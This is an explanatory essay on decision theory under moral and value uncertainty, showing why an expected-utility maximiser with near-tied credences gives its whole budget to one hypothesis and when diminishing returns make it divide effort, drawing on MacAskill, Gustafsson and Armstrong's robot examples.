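# Why an expected-utility maximiser torn between two values may pursue only one of them

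## Uncertainty about what is valuable

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose without knowing everything that bears on the choice. Under its standard rule, the agent scores each possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Textbook cases mostly involve uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain or whether an egg is rotten. But someone who knew all the facts could still be unsure which outcomes are worth having, and a number of philosophers have extended the rule to cover this uncertainty. Under the extended rule, an agent who is unsure which of two things is valuable, and thinks one only slightly more likely than the other, will often spend its whole budget on the likelier one, a result many people find hard to accept.

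A donor is deciding where to give this year's money. She knows how many cases of malaria it could prevent now, and how much climate damage it could instead avert for people not yet born, but she doesn't know which matters more. She is 51% confident that health charities matter most and 49% confident that future generations do. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a similar donor with a 60/40 split, and stipulates that she knows exactly what each donation will achieve, so she is uncertain only about value.

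Each of the donor's candidate answers is a value hypothesis, meaning a view about what is worth pursuing, expressed as a function that scores outcomes. If U1 is the health hypothesis and U2 is the future-generations hypothesis, then U1(A) is the score of option A if health matters most, and U2(A) is its score if future generations do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the standard book on the subject, allows a value hypothesis to concern a single consideration, such as whether killing is morally equivalent to letting die, rather than a whole moral system. A value hypothesis can also be non-moral. Rebecca, a character in the book, is choosing how to live and cannot decide whether a good life consists in pleasure or in self-realisation.

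MacAskill and his co-authors think that doubt about what is valuable should be common, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people tend to be overconfident. In research that their book cites, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Extending this result to ethics is an inference, since the research used questions whose answers an experimenter could check, and nobody can check fundamental moral claims that way. These reasons for doubt also don't show that credences should be as close as 51% and 49%. A near-tie, in which two hypotheses have almost the same credence and comparable stakes, is a special case. It deserves attention because the contrast between a tiny difference in belief and a total difference in spending is greatest there.

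### Credence and the combined score

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a hypothesis. If U1 and U2 are the only hypotheses, their credences must add up to 1, so we can write p for U1 and 1−p for U2. The donor has p = 0.51. Real people rarely have credences this precise, and MacAskill and colleagues treat the numbers as a convenience on which nothing in their book depends. But the numbers do matter in a near-tie, where a shift of two percentage points is enough to change which hypothesis has the higher credence.

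The second ingredient is expected utility, the average of an option's possible scores, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) writes the expected utility of a lottery that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on as p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where u is the agent's utility function. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 3/4. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and that lottery, Bangkok must also have a utility of 3/4. Utilities of this kind show how far apart the options are as well as how they rank.

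For an agent with two value hypotheses, the same averaging gives every option a combined score:

V = p·U1 + (1−p)·U2

Lloyd works through a small table with the same odds as the donor's. His options are abstract, but they could stand for grants. Option A could be cheap coal power for rural hospitals, which is excellent for health now but harms later generations. Option C could be a campaign to close such power stations without replacing them. Option B could be solar power for the hospitals, which costs a little more than coal and helps the climate a little less than closure.

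| Option | U1 (credence 0.51) | U2 (credence 0.49) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

For A the sum is 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × (−10) = 5.1 − 4.9 = 0.2. For B it is 0.51 × 9 + 0.49 × 9 = 9. For C it is 0.51 × (−10) + 0.49 × 10 = −0.2. B has by far the highest sum, although the agent knows that B is not the best option, because A is better if U1 is right and C is better if U2 is right. Philosophers call this a Jackson case, after Frank Jackson, who described a doctor choosing between three drugs. Two of the drugs will each either cure or kill the patient, depending on which of two illnesses he has, and the doctor cannot find out which he has. The third will cure him almost completely in either case, so she should clearly give him that one.

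An agent who maximises V can therefore compromise. But the table includes an option that is nearly the best on both hypotheses, and the donor with two charities has no such option. She can only move money from one charity to the other. Let her budget be 1, and let x be the share that goes to the cause favoured by U1, so that 1−x goes to the cause favoured by U2. An all-in allocation is one with x = 1 or x = 0. An even-handed allocation is any division that leaves each credible hypothesis a substantial share, such as 50/50, 51/49 or perhaps 70/30. If every pound does as much good as the one before, and the stakes are equal, V is highest when x = 1. Yet Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, report that people in this position feel a powerful pull towards splitting the money, and are content with some division in the middle but with neither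 extreme. Their evidence is only anecdotal, but few readers will find it surprising.

### Whether the two scores can be added

The formula for V adds a number from one hypothesis to a number from another, so the sum is meaningful only if both hypotheses measure value in comparable units.

How much comparability the formula needs becomes clear from the difference between two options:

V(A) − V(B) = p·[U1(A) − U1(B)] + (1−p)·[U2(A) − U2(B)]

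Adding 100 to every score under U2 leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and so leaves the choice unchanged. The zero point of each hypothesis therefore does not matter. But multiplying every score under U2 by 3 triples the second bracket, which may reverse the choice. The agent therefore needs what MacAskill and his co-authors call unit-comparability, which means it must make sense to claim that the gap between A and B under U1 is, for example, twice the gap between C and D under U2.

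Preferences alone do not supply such a unit. The traveller's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 could just as well be 1, 4 and 5, since the relative spacing is the same. Two travellers may also rank all the options and lotteries the same way, though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain why such numbers do not permit comparisons between people. Comparisons between moral theories face a similar difficulty.

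Some philosophers think there is no way to compare how much is at stake under different moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote Edward Gracely's claim that "the differing visions of different systems cannot be directly compared", and they ask how one would put a theory that contains only permissions and prohibitions on the same scale as a theory that contains only better and worse outcomes. Lloyd also uses a numerical example from Brian Hedden and MacAskill. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per head. The example assumes that one unit of total happiness matters as much under the total view as one unit of average happiness does under the average view. If the world's population then grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves,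 the stakes are 12 billion times greater under the total view. That looks absurd, and Lloyd argues that any other fixed exchange rate gives equally implausible results in some other case.

MacAskill and his co-authors reply that some comparisons seem obvious. If two utilitarians agree about everything that concerns human beings and differ only over whether animals count, saving one human life surely matters equally on both views. Lloyd denies even this, because human welfare might matter more on a view where nothing else matters. His denial seems strained for theories so closely related, but the average and total case is a real difficulty. Together, the two cases suggest that some pairs of hypotheses may be comparable and others not. The donor's two hypotheses are fairly easy to compare, because both concern benefits to people and they differ mainly in how much weight to give the people of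 each period. The all-in result assumes that the units are comparable, so anyone who rejects that assumption has no V to maximise.

### Uncertain facts, uncertain values and conflicting people

The sum p·U1 + (1−p)·U2 appears in three situations that differ in more than subject matter, and an intuition that is sound in one may not hold in another.

Suppose first that a donor has no doubts about value and wants to add as many years of healthy life as she can. She must fund one or both of two drugs, only one of which works against the local strain of a disease, and she assigns a probability of 0.51 to its being the first. Here U1 and U2 are the healthy years her money would produce in two possible states of the world, rather than rival views of what matters, so they already share a common unit. If she funds only the first drug and it works, nobody loses anything because she didn't fund the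 second, which would have been useless.

The donor who hesitates between health and future generations is uncertain about values. If U1 is right, her money did more good in the health charity than it would have done elsewhere, but if U2 is right, she has made a serious mistake. People in the next century will have interests whichever hypothesis is correct, and she is unsure how heavily those interests should weigh against present needs. U2 itself, however, is a hypothesis and has no welfare to lose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model moral theories as parties to a negotiation, but they point out that the talk of bargaining is "only metaphorical" and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree.

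Finally, a trustee might divide a fund between two sisters, putting a weight of 0.51 on the elder's welfare and 0.49 on the younger's. The arithmetic is the same, but p is now the weight on one sister's welfare, not a probability. Both sisters exist and want the money, and if the elder gets everything, the younger certainly goes without. No discovery could show that the younger had nothing at stake. She therefore has a complaint about fairness that has no counterpart when a hypothesis turns out to be false. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that an even-handed allocation is fairer to both hypotheses.

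MacAskill and his co-authors hold that an agent should treat uncertainty about values in the same way as uncertainty about facts. Their best argument concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it would be wrong to eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to put a great deal of effort into finding out which kind she had before she could order dinner, which seems bizarre. MacAskill and his co-authors also answer the worry that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. They reply that the thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, yet 10 cents is a sensible price for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

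Lloyd resists the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. A gambler who bets on thousands of rolls of a die can expect the results to average out, which is one traditional reason for maximising expected utility. Moral errors do not average out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every other choice of the same type. This is correct, but it separates values from facts less cleanly than Lloyd suggests, since a donor who is mistaken about which drug works will also be mistaken about every dose. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that a rule for moral uncertainty, like a rule for settling disputes among people, should select good compromises rather than good gambles. That is clearly right for the sisters, but extending it to hypotheses needs a further argument, because hypotheses are not people who can receive a concession.

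### Two rules for moral uncertainty

Almost every discussion of these cases includes two rules from the literature on moral uncertainty. Both are defined in terms of "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory.

An agent following Maximise Expected Choice-Worthiness treats moral theories as value hypotheses and chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted choice-worthiness. With two theories, this is the option with the highest V. MacAskill and his co-authors defend the rule for cases where the theories are comparable and where they rank options and also measure the differences in value between them.

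My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the moral theory with the highest credence and ignoring the rest. Gracely proposed it in 1996. The rule never adds scores across theories, so it needs no common unit.

The rules lead to different choices in the table of grants. An agent who follows My Favourite Theory chooses A, the coal power, because U1 has 51% of the credence, and ignores the 49% chance of serious harm. An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness chooses B. When the stakes are equal, the donor with two charities gives everything to health under either rule, but for different reasons. If the stakes under U2 were ten times as great, a donor who maximises V would switch to future generations, but one who follows My Favourite Theory would not.

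My Favourite Theory also depends on how the agent counts theories, which matters a good deal in a near-tie. Suppose the donor divides her health hypothesis into two versions, one that counts lives saved and one that counts years of healthy life, and gives them 26% and 25%. The two versions have identical implications for her present choice, but her favourite theory is now the future-generations hypothesis, at 49%, so the whole budget goes to future generations instead of health. V is unchanged, since 0.26·U1 + 0.25·U1 is still 0.51·U1. MacAskill and his co-authors raise this objection with the example of a utilitarian whose 60% credence is split into two halves, each smaller than the 40% credence in a rival theory.

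Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, answer that two versions of a theory count as one if the agent is certain of never facing a choice on which they differ. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so most people would have to divide their credence among many theories, with very little in each. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of an agent who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. All 98 versions favour the same option, but My Favourite Theory requires the agent to choose the one that utilitarianism favours instead.

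## Why a small lead in probability takes the whole budget

The donor has a budget of 1, two charities, and a credence of 0.51 that health matters most. To find the division with the highest expected utility, we need a score for every way of dividing the money. Suppose that every pound does as much good as the one before, and let each hypothesis's score be the share of the budget that goes to its cause. Then U1 = x and U2 = 1−x. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so the stakes are equal, and the combined score becomes

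V = p·x + (1−p)·(1−x) = (1−p) + (2p−1)·x

The graph of V against x is a straight line with slope 2p−1. For the donor the slope is 0.02, so V rises from 0.49 at x = 0, where the climate charity receives everything, to 0.51 at x = 1, where the health charity does. Because the line rises, the best choice is x = 1. If p were below 1/2, the line would fall and the best choice would be x = 0. The line is flat only when p is exactly 1/2, and then every division is equally good.

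If the donor moves one pound from climate to health, she gains 0.51 of a pound's worth of expected value and loses 0.49. The same is true of every pound in the budget, because in this set-up neither charity becomes less useful as it receives more. If moving one pound is an improvement, so is moving all of them. Stopping at a 51/49 split would make sense only if the next pound differed in some way from the one she had just moved, as it would with diminishing returns.

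*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay on whether uncertainty about goals makes powerful optimisation safer, explains that the weight on a hypothesis sets the rate at which the agent will trade one score for another. It does not set shares of resources, though many people expect a 51% credence to get 51% of the money. At p = 0.51, the donor should give up one unit of U2 for anything more than 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, units of U1. Her budget always lets her trade one unit of U2 for a full unit of U1, so she should spend all of it on U1. A comment under the essay adds the case of an AI system with 50% credence in a goal of making paperclips and 50% in a goal of making staples. Those credences do not imply that the system should turn half the universe into each.

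Unequal stakes move the tipping point, but on either side of it the donor should still give everything to one charity. If a pound does b times as much good under U2 as under U1, the slope is p − (1−p)·b, which is zero when p = b/(1+b). With b = 2, the tipping point is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

### Why the best option is a corner

With three charities, the possible divisions of the budget form a triangle. Its corners are the three ways of giving everything to one charity, and every other division is a mixture of the corners. Say the corners have combined scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the donor gives the three charities 50%, 30% and 20% of the money. Because V is linear, the score of her mixture is the same mixture of the corners' scores:

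0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.355

An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no mixture can beat the best corner.

The general proof has the same form. If a set of options has flat sides and corners c₁, …, cₙ, we can write each point in it as λ₁c₁ + … + λₙcₙ, where the λs are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If V is linear, that point's score is λ₁V(c₁) + … + λₙV(cₙ), which is at most the highest corner score. A mixture can match that score only if every corner with positive weight ties for best. So unless there is a tie, the maximum lies at a single corner.

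The argument also covers agents that make a long series of choices. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. It describes a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by how often it leads to each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points representing all possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, whose corners represent policies that never randomise. Expected reward is linear across this solid, so at least one corner is always among the best policies. This also holds when the agent is uncertain between two reward functions, because their credence-weighted sum is itself a reward function.

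However, a corner is not always an all-in allocation. In the earlier table of grants, solar power for the hospitals was a separate option rather than a mixture of coal and closure, so it was also a corner, and it had the highest V. The argument excludes mixtures of options, and it leads to all-in spending only where each corner serves a single hypothesis, as with the donor's two charities.

On a graph with U1 on the horizontal axis and U2 on the vertical, the donor's possible divisions lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This line is her Pareto frontier, the set of options from which she cannot serve one hypothesis better without serving the other worse. Points with equal V also lie on straight lines, with slope −p/(1−p). Her best choice is the last point of the frontier that one of these lines touches as it moves outwards. At p = 0.51 their slope is −1.04, slightly steeper than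 the frontier's slope of −1, and the best choice is (1, 0), which gives the whole budget to health. At p = 0.49 their slope is −0.96, slightly shallower than the frontier's, and the best choice is (0, 1). This small change in slope moves the best choice from one end of the frontier to the other because the frontier is straight. If it curved outwards, the best choice would move along it gradually as p changed.

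### The jump at one half

As p rises from 0.499 to 0.501, the best x jumps from 0 to 1, but the value the agent achieves barely changes. The highest attainable V is the larger of p and 1−p, so it falls from 0.501 to 0.5 and then rises back to 0.501. Problems of this kind often behave this way. A theorem that Claude Berge proved in 1959 guarantees, under mild conditions, that the best attainable score changes continuously with a parameter, but it does not guarantee this for the option that attains it. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour in an example with two situations and two actions, where the best policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle between two rewards passes a threshold.

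The jump is harmless as measured by V, because it happens at the one credence where all the divisions are equally good. It can still look odd to an observer. A donor whose credence in the health hypothesis falls from 51% this year to 49% next year will give everything to health and then everything to climate. She will have split her money evenly over the two years, although she never judged an even split to be best.

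The table gives some of the possible divisions at p = 0.501.

| Share to U1 | U1 | U2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |

When U1 leads, a division falls short of the best V by (2p−1)·(1−x). At p = 0.501, an even split lowers V by only 0.001, because two large changes almost cancel out. Raising U2 from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.2495 to V, while lowering U1 from 1 to 0.5 subtracts 0.501 × 0.5 = 0.2505. Any separate consideration in favour of sharing therefore needs to be worth only slightly more than 0.001 to reverse the choice.

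Safety is one obvious reason to prefer the even split. The all-in allocation scores 1 if U1 is right and 0 if U2 is right, whereas the even split scores 0.5 either way. V does not reflect this difference in spread, because it is only an average. The usual justification is that utilities already include the agent's attitude to risk. The traveller's utility of 3/4 for Bangkok meant that she was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. In the same way, a utility of 0.5 for an outcome means that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and an even chance of 1 or 0. If the agent prefers the safe outcome, its utility must be higher than 0.5, so the original figure was wrong.

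This justification works well when a single set of preferences ranks the gamble's outcomes. It is less secure for the donor, whose scores count pounds that do good and whose gamble is over which hypothesis is correct. U1 could settle how she should treat risks to people's health, and U2 how she should treat risks to future generations, but neither settles how she should treat the risk of having followed the wrong hypothesis. A donor who maximises V assumes that she should be neutral about that risk, and the derivation above relies on this assumption without supporting it.

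Someone who rejects neutrality altogether might maximise the lower of the two scores. This worst-case rule picks the even split at p = 0.501, but it also picks it at p = 0.99, where this lowers V by 0.49. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that an agent that looks only at the lowest score may give up an unlimited amount of value elsewhere for a tiny chance of raising it. He also argues that anyone with a good reason for caution can build that caution into the scores and then average as before, though he admits that he has not fully proved this. A commenter on his essay replies that worst-case reasoning is appropriate when an opponent picks the true answer, as when an enemy lays mines on the roads one might take. The reply is fair, but it gives the donor little reason to adopt the rule, because no opponent chooses which value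 hypothesis is correct.

### Armstrong's robot

Armstrong's own example of the all-in result, from 2019, is a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square left or right, or stay put. Under U1 it earns one point for every turn it spends on the left square, and under U2 one point for every turn on the right square. The centre square earns nothing under either. The robot gives U1 a probability of 50.1% and U2 49.9%, and it can never find out which is correct.

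The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 in expectation and a turn on the right 0.499. Since the robot learns nothing, this comparison is the same on every turn. The budget here consists of turns instead of pounds, but expected value is still linear in how the budget is divided.

The only difference between the robot and the donor is that the robot loses turns when it splits its time between the two sides. If it walks back and forth, it spends one turn in four on the left, one in four on the right and the other two in the centre, so it averages only 0.25 points per turn whichever hypothesis is correct. It would waste far less by crossing just once. Suppose it has 1,000 turns and begins on the left square. If it spends 500 turns there, one in the centre and 499 on the right, its expected total is 0.501 × 500 + 0.499 × 499 = 499.501, compared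 with 501 for staying put. Of the 1.499 points it gives up, 0.499 comes from the crossing. The remaining point comes from the difference in credence, and the robot would lose it even if it could jump straight across.

### Would both sides have agreed?

Most people feel that the robot treats U2 badly. Armstrong answers that the policy would be preferable under both reward functions before anyone knows which will have the higher credence, but not under both once the credences are known.

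We can restate the argument by imagining an advocate who cares only about turns the robot spends on the right square. She must choose a rule for the robot without knowing its credences. She knows that it will be unsure between her hypothesis and one rival, that no turn can earn points under both, and that hers is equally likely to be the more or the less probable of the two. If the robot pursues only the more probable hypothesis, she has a 1/2 chance of one point per turn and a 1/2 chance of nothing, which averages 0.5. If it walks back and forth, she gets 0.25. So she chooses the first rule, and an advocate for the left square would choose it for the same reason. If the credences turn out to be 50.1% for the left and 49.9% for the right, the advocate for the right square will wish the robot had gone right, but before learning the credences she would have accepted the rule that sent it left.

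The gap between 0.5 and 0.25 comes entirely from turns wasted in the centre. The donor wastes nothing by moving money between charities. An even split gives each advocate exactly 0.5 and the all-in rule gives each an average of 0.5, so neither advocate has a reason to prefer either rule. Armstrong points out that his advocates would be equally happy with a robot that followed the less probable hypothesis, or a hypothesis picked at random. His argument supports following the less probable hypothesis just as strongly as the more probable one, so it cannot explain why a lead in probability should matter.

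A lead matters only if credence has some connection with truth. Credences are calibrated if, for example, hypotheses that receive a credence of 0.501 are correct 50.1% of the time. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) calculates the probability that a correct theory takes the lead. An agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories and expects news that is equally likely to favour either. The news will raise the agent's credence in the theory it favours to 1/2 + ε. The probability that the first theory is correct and the news favours it is (1/2 + ε) × 1/2. Dividing this by 1/2, the probability that the first theory is correct, gives the probability that the news favours the theory if it is correct, which is 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.001, a correct theory has a 0.501 chance of leading.

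Suppose each advocate now considers only the case in which her own hypothesis is correct, since otherwise its score measures nothing of value. The all-in rule, which puts the whole budget on the more probable hypothesis, gives her an average of 0.501. An even split or a coin toss gives her 0.5, and putting everything on the less probable hypothesis gives her 0.499. Both advocates should therefore prefer the all-in rule, though only by 0.001, even when splitting carries no penalty.

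This is the same thousandth that separated the two allocations in V, because the two advocates are in symmetrical positions and the rule must therefore offer each of them what it offers on average. So prior agreement mostly restates the case for maximising V rather than adding to it, and it relies on the same assumption of neutrality about spread. An advocate who disliked risk even slightly would give up a thousandth of a point for a guaranteed half. She would also refuse the all-in rule if she suspected that the agent's credences were biased against correct hypotheses like hers.

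The agreement is also imaginary. The donor may never have been at a point where her two hypotheses were equally likely to come out ahead, and nobody negotiated on their behalf. Even if separate agents had really made such an agreement, it would be a further question whether it still bound them afterwards. The argument does answer the complaint that the rule is biased against U2, because the rule would have given U1 nothing if the credences had been reversed.

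### Following the total instead of the favourite

In all these cases, My Favourite Theory leads to the same choices as maximising V, but only because there are two hypotheses with equal stakes and each pound or turn counts under only one of them.

With a third hypothesis, My Favourite Theory and maximising V can lead to different choices, as they did for the utilitarian whose 60% credence was split into two halves. Suppose the donor has a credence of 0.4 that present health matters most, 0.3 that future generations do, and 0.3 that wild species do. She can fund a clinic, which scores 1 under the health hypothesis and 0 under the others, or a forest reserve, which scores 0 under the health hypothesis and 1 under the other two. The clinic has a V of 0.4, and the reserve has a V of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A donor who follows My Favourite Theory gives the whole budget to the clinic, but one who maximises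 V gives it all to the reserve. The V-maximiser would still choose the reserve if it scored only 0.7 under each of its two hypotheses, since its V would be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is higher than the clinic's 0.4.

Here maximising V still leads to an all-in choice, but the most probable hypothesis gets nothing. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* shows that, in general, a hypothesis is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its credence is above 1/2. Otherwise, the other hypotheses may all favour an option that scores nothing under it. This holds as long as every hypothesis scores options over the same range, and it is a worst case, because plausible hypotheses usually agree about a good deal.

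Jumps also matter more under My Favourite Theory. Suppose a pound given to climate does ten times as much good under U2 as a pound given to health does under U1. A donor who maximises V switches charities at p = 10/11, where both are worth about 0.91 to her. A donor who follows My Favourite Theory switches at p = 1/2, where giving everything to health is worth 0.5 and giving everything to climate is worth 5, so a tiny shift in her credence could change the expected value of her gift tenfold.

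Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, but a test much like Armstrong's turned him against it. His agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and then receives news that favours one of them. She will then face a choice in which going up scores 5 under the favoured theory and 1 under the other, while going down scores 4 under both. If she follows My Favourite Theory, she will go up whichever theory the news favours. Suppose the news has a 0.501 probability of favouring the correct theory. Her plan then has an expected score of 0.501 × 5 + 0.499 × 1 = 3.004 if T1 is correct, and the same if T2 is correct. Always going down scores 4 under each, so an advocate of either theory would reject My Favourite Theory in advance. Each comparison stays within a single theory, so a defender of My Favourite Theory cannot escape the objection by denying that the theories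 share a common unit of value. It does seem contrived that the news determines which choice the agent faces, but Gustafsson also constructs a more complex case without this feature.

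## When the maximiser divides its effort

Whether the donor gives everything to one cause depends on her circumstances as well as on the rule she follows. In the cases so far, every pound does as much good as the one before, no single grant helps both causes, and she never learns which hypothesis is right. If any of these conditions fails, an agent that maximises V may divide its effort, so a split budget does not by itself show that someone has stopped maximising expected utility.

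### Diminishing returns

A health charity with a small budget will send mosquito nets to the villages with the most malaria. With a larger budget it moves on to places where fewer people fall ill, so each further pound prevents fewer cases. Economists say that such a charity has diminishing returns. A convenient way to model them is to suppose that a share x of the budget has an effect of x^a, where a lies between 0 and 1. When a = 0.5, doubling a grant multiplies its effect by 1.41 instead of 2, and as a rises towards 1 the returns become closer to linear. If the same a applies to both charities, the combined score is

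V = p·x^a + (1−p)·(1−x)^a

Moving a little more money to health raises the first term at a rate of a·p·x^(a−1) and lowers the second at a rate of a·(1−p)·(1−x)^(a−1). At the best division the gain exactly offsets the loss. Setting the two rates equal and rearranging gives

x/(1−x) = (p/(1−p))^(1/(1−a))

The ratio of the two grants is therefore the ratio of the two credences, raised to the power 1/(1−a). Neither charity ends up with nothing, because x^(a−1) grows without limit as x approaches 0. The first few pounds given to a neglected charity always add more to V than the last few given to its rival. For the donor with p = 0.51, the formula gives these results:

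| a | Effect of doubling a grant | Best x | V at the best x | V at x = 1 | V at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×1.41 | 0.52 | 0.7072 | 0.51 | 0.7071 |
| 0.9 | ×1.87 | 0.60 | 0.5368 | 0.51 | 0.5359 |
| 0.99 | ×1.99 | 0.98 | 0.5101 | 0.51 | 0.5035 |
| 1 | ×2 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

With a = 0.5 the donor splits her money almost evenly, and giving it all to one side would lose more than a quarter of the value she could achieve. With a = 0.99 she is nearly all-in again. When the best split is close to even, it is roughly x = 1/2 + (p−1/2)/(1−a), so a credence 0.01 above one half puts her spending share 0.02 above one half at a = 0.5 and 0.10 above it at a = 0.9. Any amount of curvature removes the jump at p = 1/2, since x now changes continuously with p, but returns have to diminish quite strongly before the maximiser treats the two hypotheses even-handedly. At a = 0.99, x still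 falls from 0.98 to 0.02 as p goes from 0.51 to 0.49.

*Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) proves a more general version of the formula for a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race. She scores her winnings by raising them to the power a. If a is below 1, she should bet on every horse, and at equal odds each horse's share of her money is proportional to its probability raised to the power 1/(1−a). As a approaches 0, her bets approach the horses' probabilities. If a is 1 or more, she should put everything on one horse.

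The odds in the race correspond to how much a pound buys for each cause. If a pound buys twice as much for future generations as for present health, a donor with linear returns and p = 0.51 gives future generations everything. If her returns diminish, she gives them 65% at a = 0.5 and 99.7% at a = 0.9, by Bleuler and colleagues' formula. Mild curvature, as at a = 0.9, therefore moves little money to the cause for which a pound buys less.

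The gambler and the donor split their money for different reasons, although the algebra is the same. The gambler's exponent reflects how much she minds risk, while the donor's reflects how much good the charities can do with more money. The donor can divide her budget and still be neutral about the risk of having followed the wrong hypothesis, so she does not need to settle whether that neutrality is justified.

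How much the curve matters to a donor depends on what other people give, because returns diminish with a charity's whole income and most donors supply a small part of that. Suppose others already give each charity K times the donor's budget, so that the two scores are (K+x)^0.5 and (K+1−x)^0.5. When K is 0, she gives 52% to health, as in the table. When K is 10, she gives it 92%, and once K passes about 12, she gives it everything. A foundation that provides most of the money in its field would therefore still split its giving, but a private donor choosing between two large charities would give everything to one, even if both have strongly diminishing returns.

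In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) gives his robot very slowly diminishing returns. (Goodharting is pursuing a flawed measure at the expense of the real goal.) The robot's nth turn on a square now scores 1/(log n + 1) points if the matching hypothesis is right. With natural logarithms, the first turn scores 1, the tenth about 0.30, the thousandth about 0.13 and the millionth about 0.07. The robot also discounts the future, so a point next turn counts as a fraction γ of a point now. For any γ below 1, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often, provided the robot gives both hypotheses some probability.

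Suppose the robot stays on the left square forever. After n turns there, its remaining discounted reward is at most p/(log n + 1) divided by 1−γ, because no later turn gives more than the next one. This bound approaches zero as n grows. The right square still gives as much as it did when the robot last left it, because its reward falls only with use. Eventually, crossing to the right must be worth more than staying, and by the same reasoning the robot will later return. Without discounting, there is no best policy, because the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

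The robot can return to a square infinitely often and still return very rarely. If it could jump straight from one square to the other, it would always take the turn with the higher credence-weighted payoff. In the logarithmic version, it would then divide its turns almost equally when its credences were nearly tied, but very unequally when they were only moderately further apart. At p = 0.501, it would have spent about 1,032 turns on the left by the time it had spent 1,000 on the right. At p = 0.75, it would spend about 7,400 turns on the left for its first 10 on the right.

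*Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, extends the idea to many candidate values. An AI agent has a budget of 1,000 to invest in 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about 5 particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it does not know which 100. An investment of 200 raises a variable to about 14, the square root of 200. If the agent maximises the average of the 5 known variables, it puts 200 into each and nothing into the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 that matter, it invests in every variable. When they all cost the same, the formula with a = 0.5 gives each known variable 100 times as much money as each uncertain one, because the agent is ten times as confident that the known variable matters and the formula squares that ratio.

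Armstrong then makes some of the doubtful variables take 40 times as much effort to raise, and the agent almost ignores them. He finds this unsatisfactory, because a world that lacks even one thing people care about may be bad. So he redefines the score as the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter. When only a few variables are harder to raise, the agent mostly gambles that people don't care about them. Once there are 40, the chance that none of them matters is below 2%, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables.

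This last change is about how goods combine, which is a separate question from which goods are real. Armstrong argues that people fear all-in outcomes because they know that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. That is persuasive for someone who is sure that both matter. But the donor's hypotheses are rivals, and if U1 is right, balance itself adds no value. However, people who say they are 51% confident in one cause and 49% in another may often mean that they are fairly sure both matter and unsure how much. If so, they have described their values wrongly, and a correct description may lead them to divide their effort.

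### Increasing returns and thresholds

Some projects become more productive as they grow, which favours concentrating on one over sharing. With a = 2, doubling a grant quadruples its effect. V is still 0.51 at x = 1, but it drops to 0.25 at an even split, and the formula for the best division now gives the worst one, at x = 0.49.

Thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose each charity wants to build a research centre that costs 60% of the donor's budget, and any smaller sum achieves nothing. An even split then scores 0 on both hypotheses, while paying for the health charity's centre has a V of 0.51. Splitting evenly therefore loses the donor 0.51, compared with only 0.01 in the linear case. But if each centre costs 40% of her budget, she can build both, and V is 1. A threshold favours concentration only when the budget is too small to reach it twice, so a donor facing the 60% thresholds would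 start sharing if she had 20% more money.

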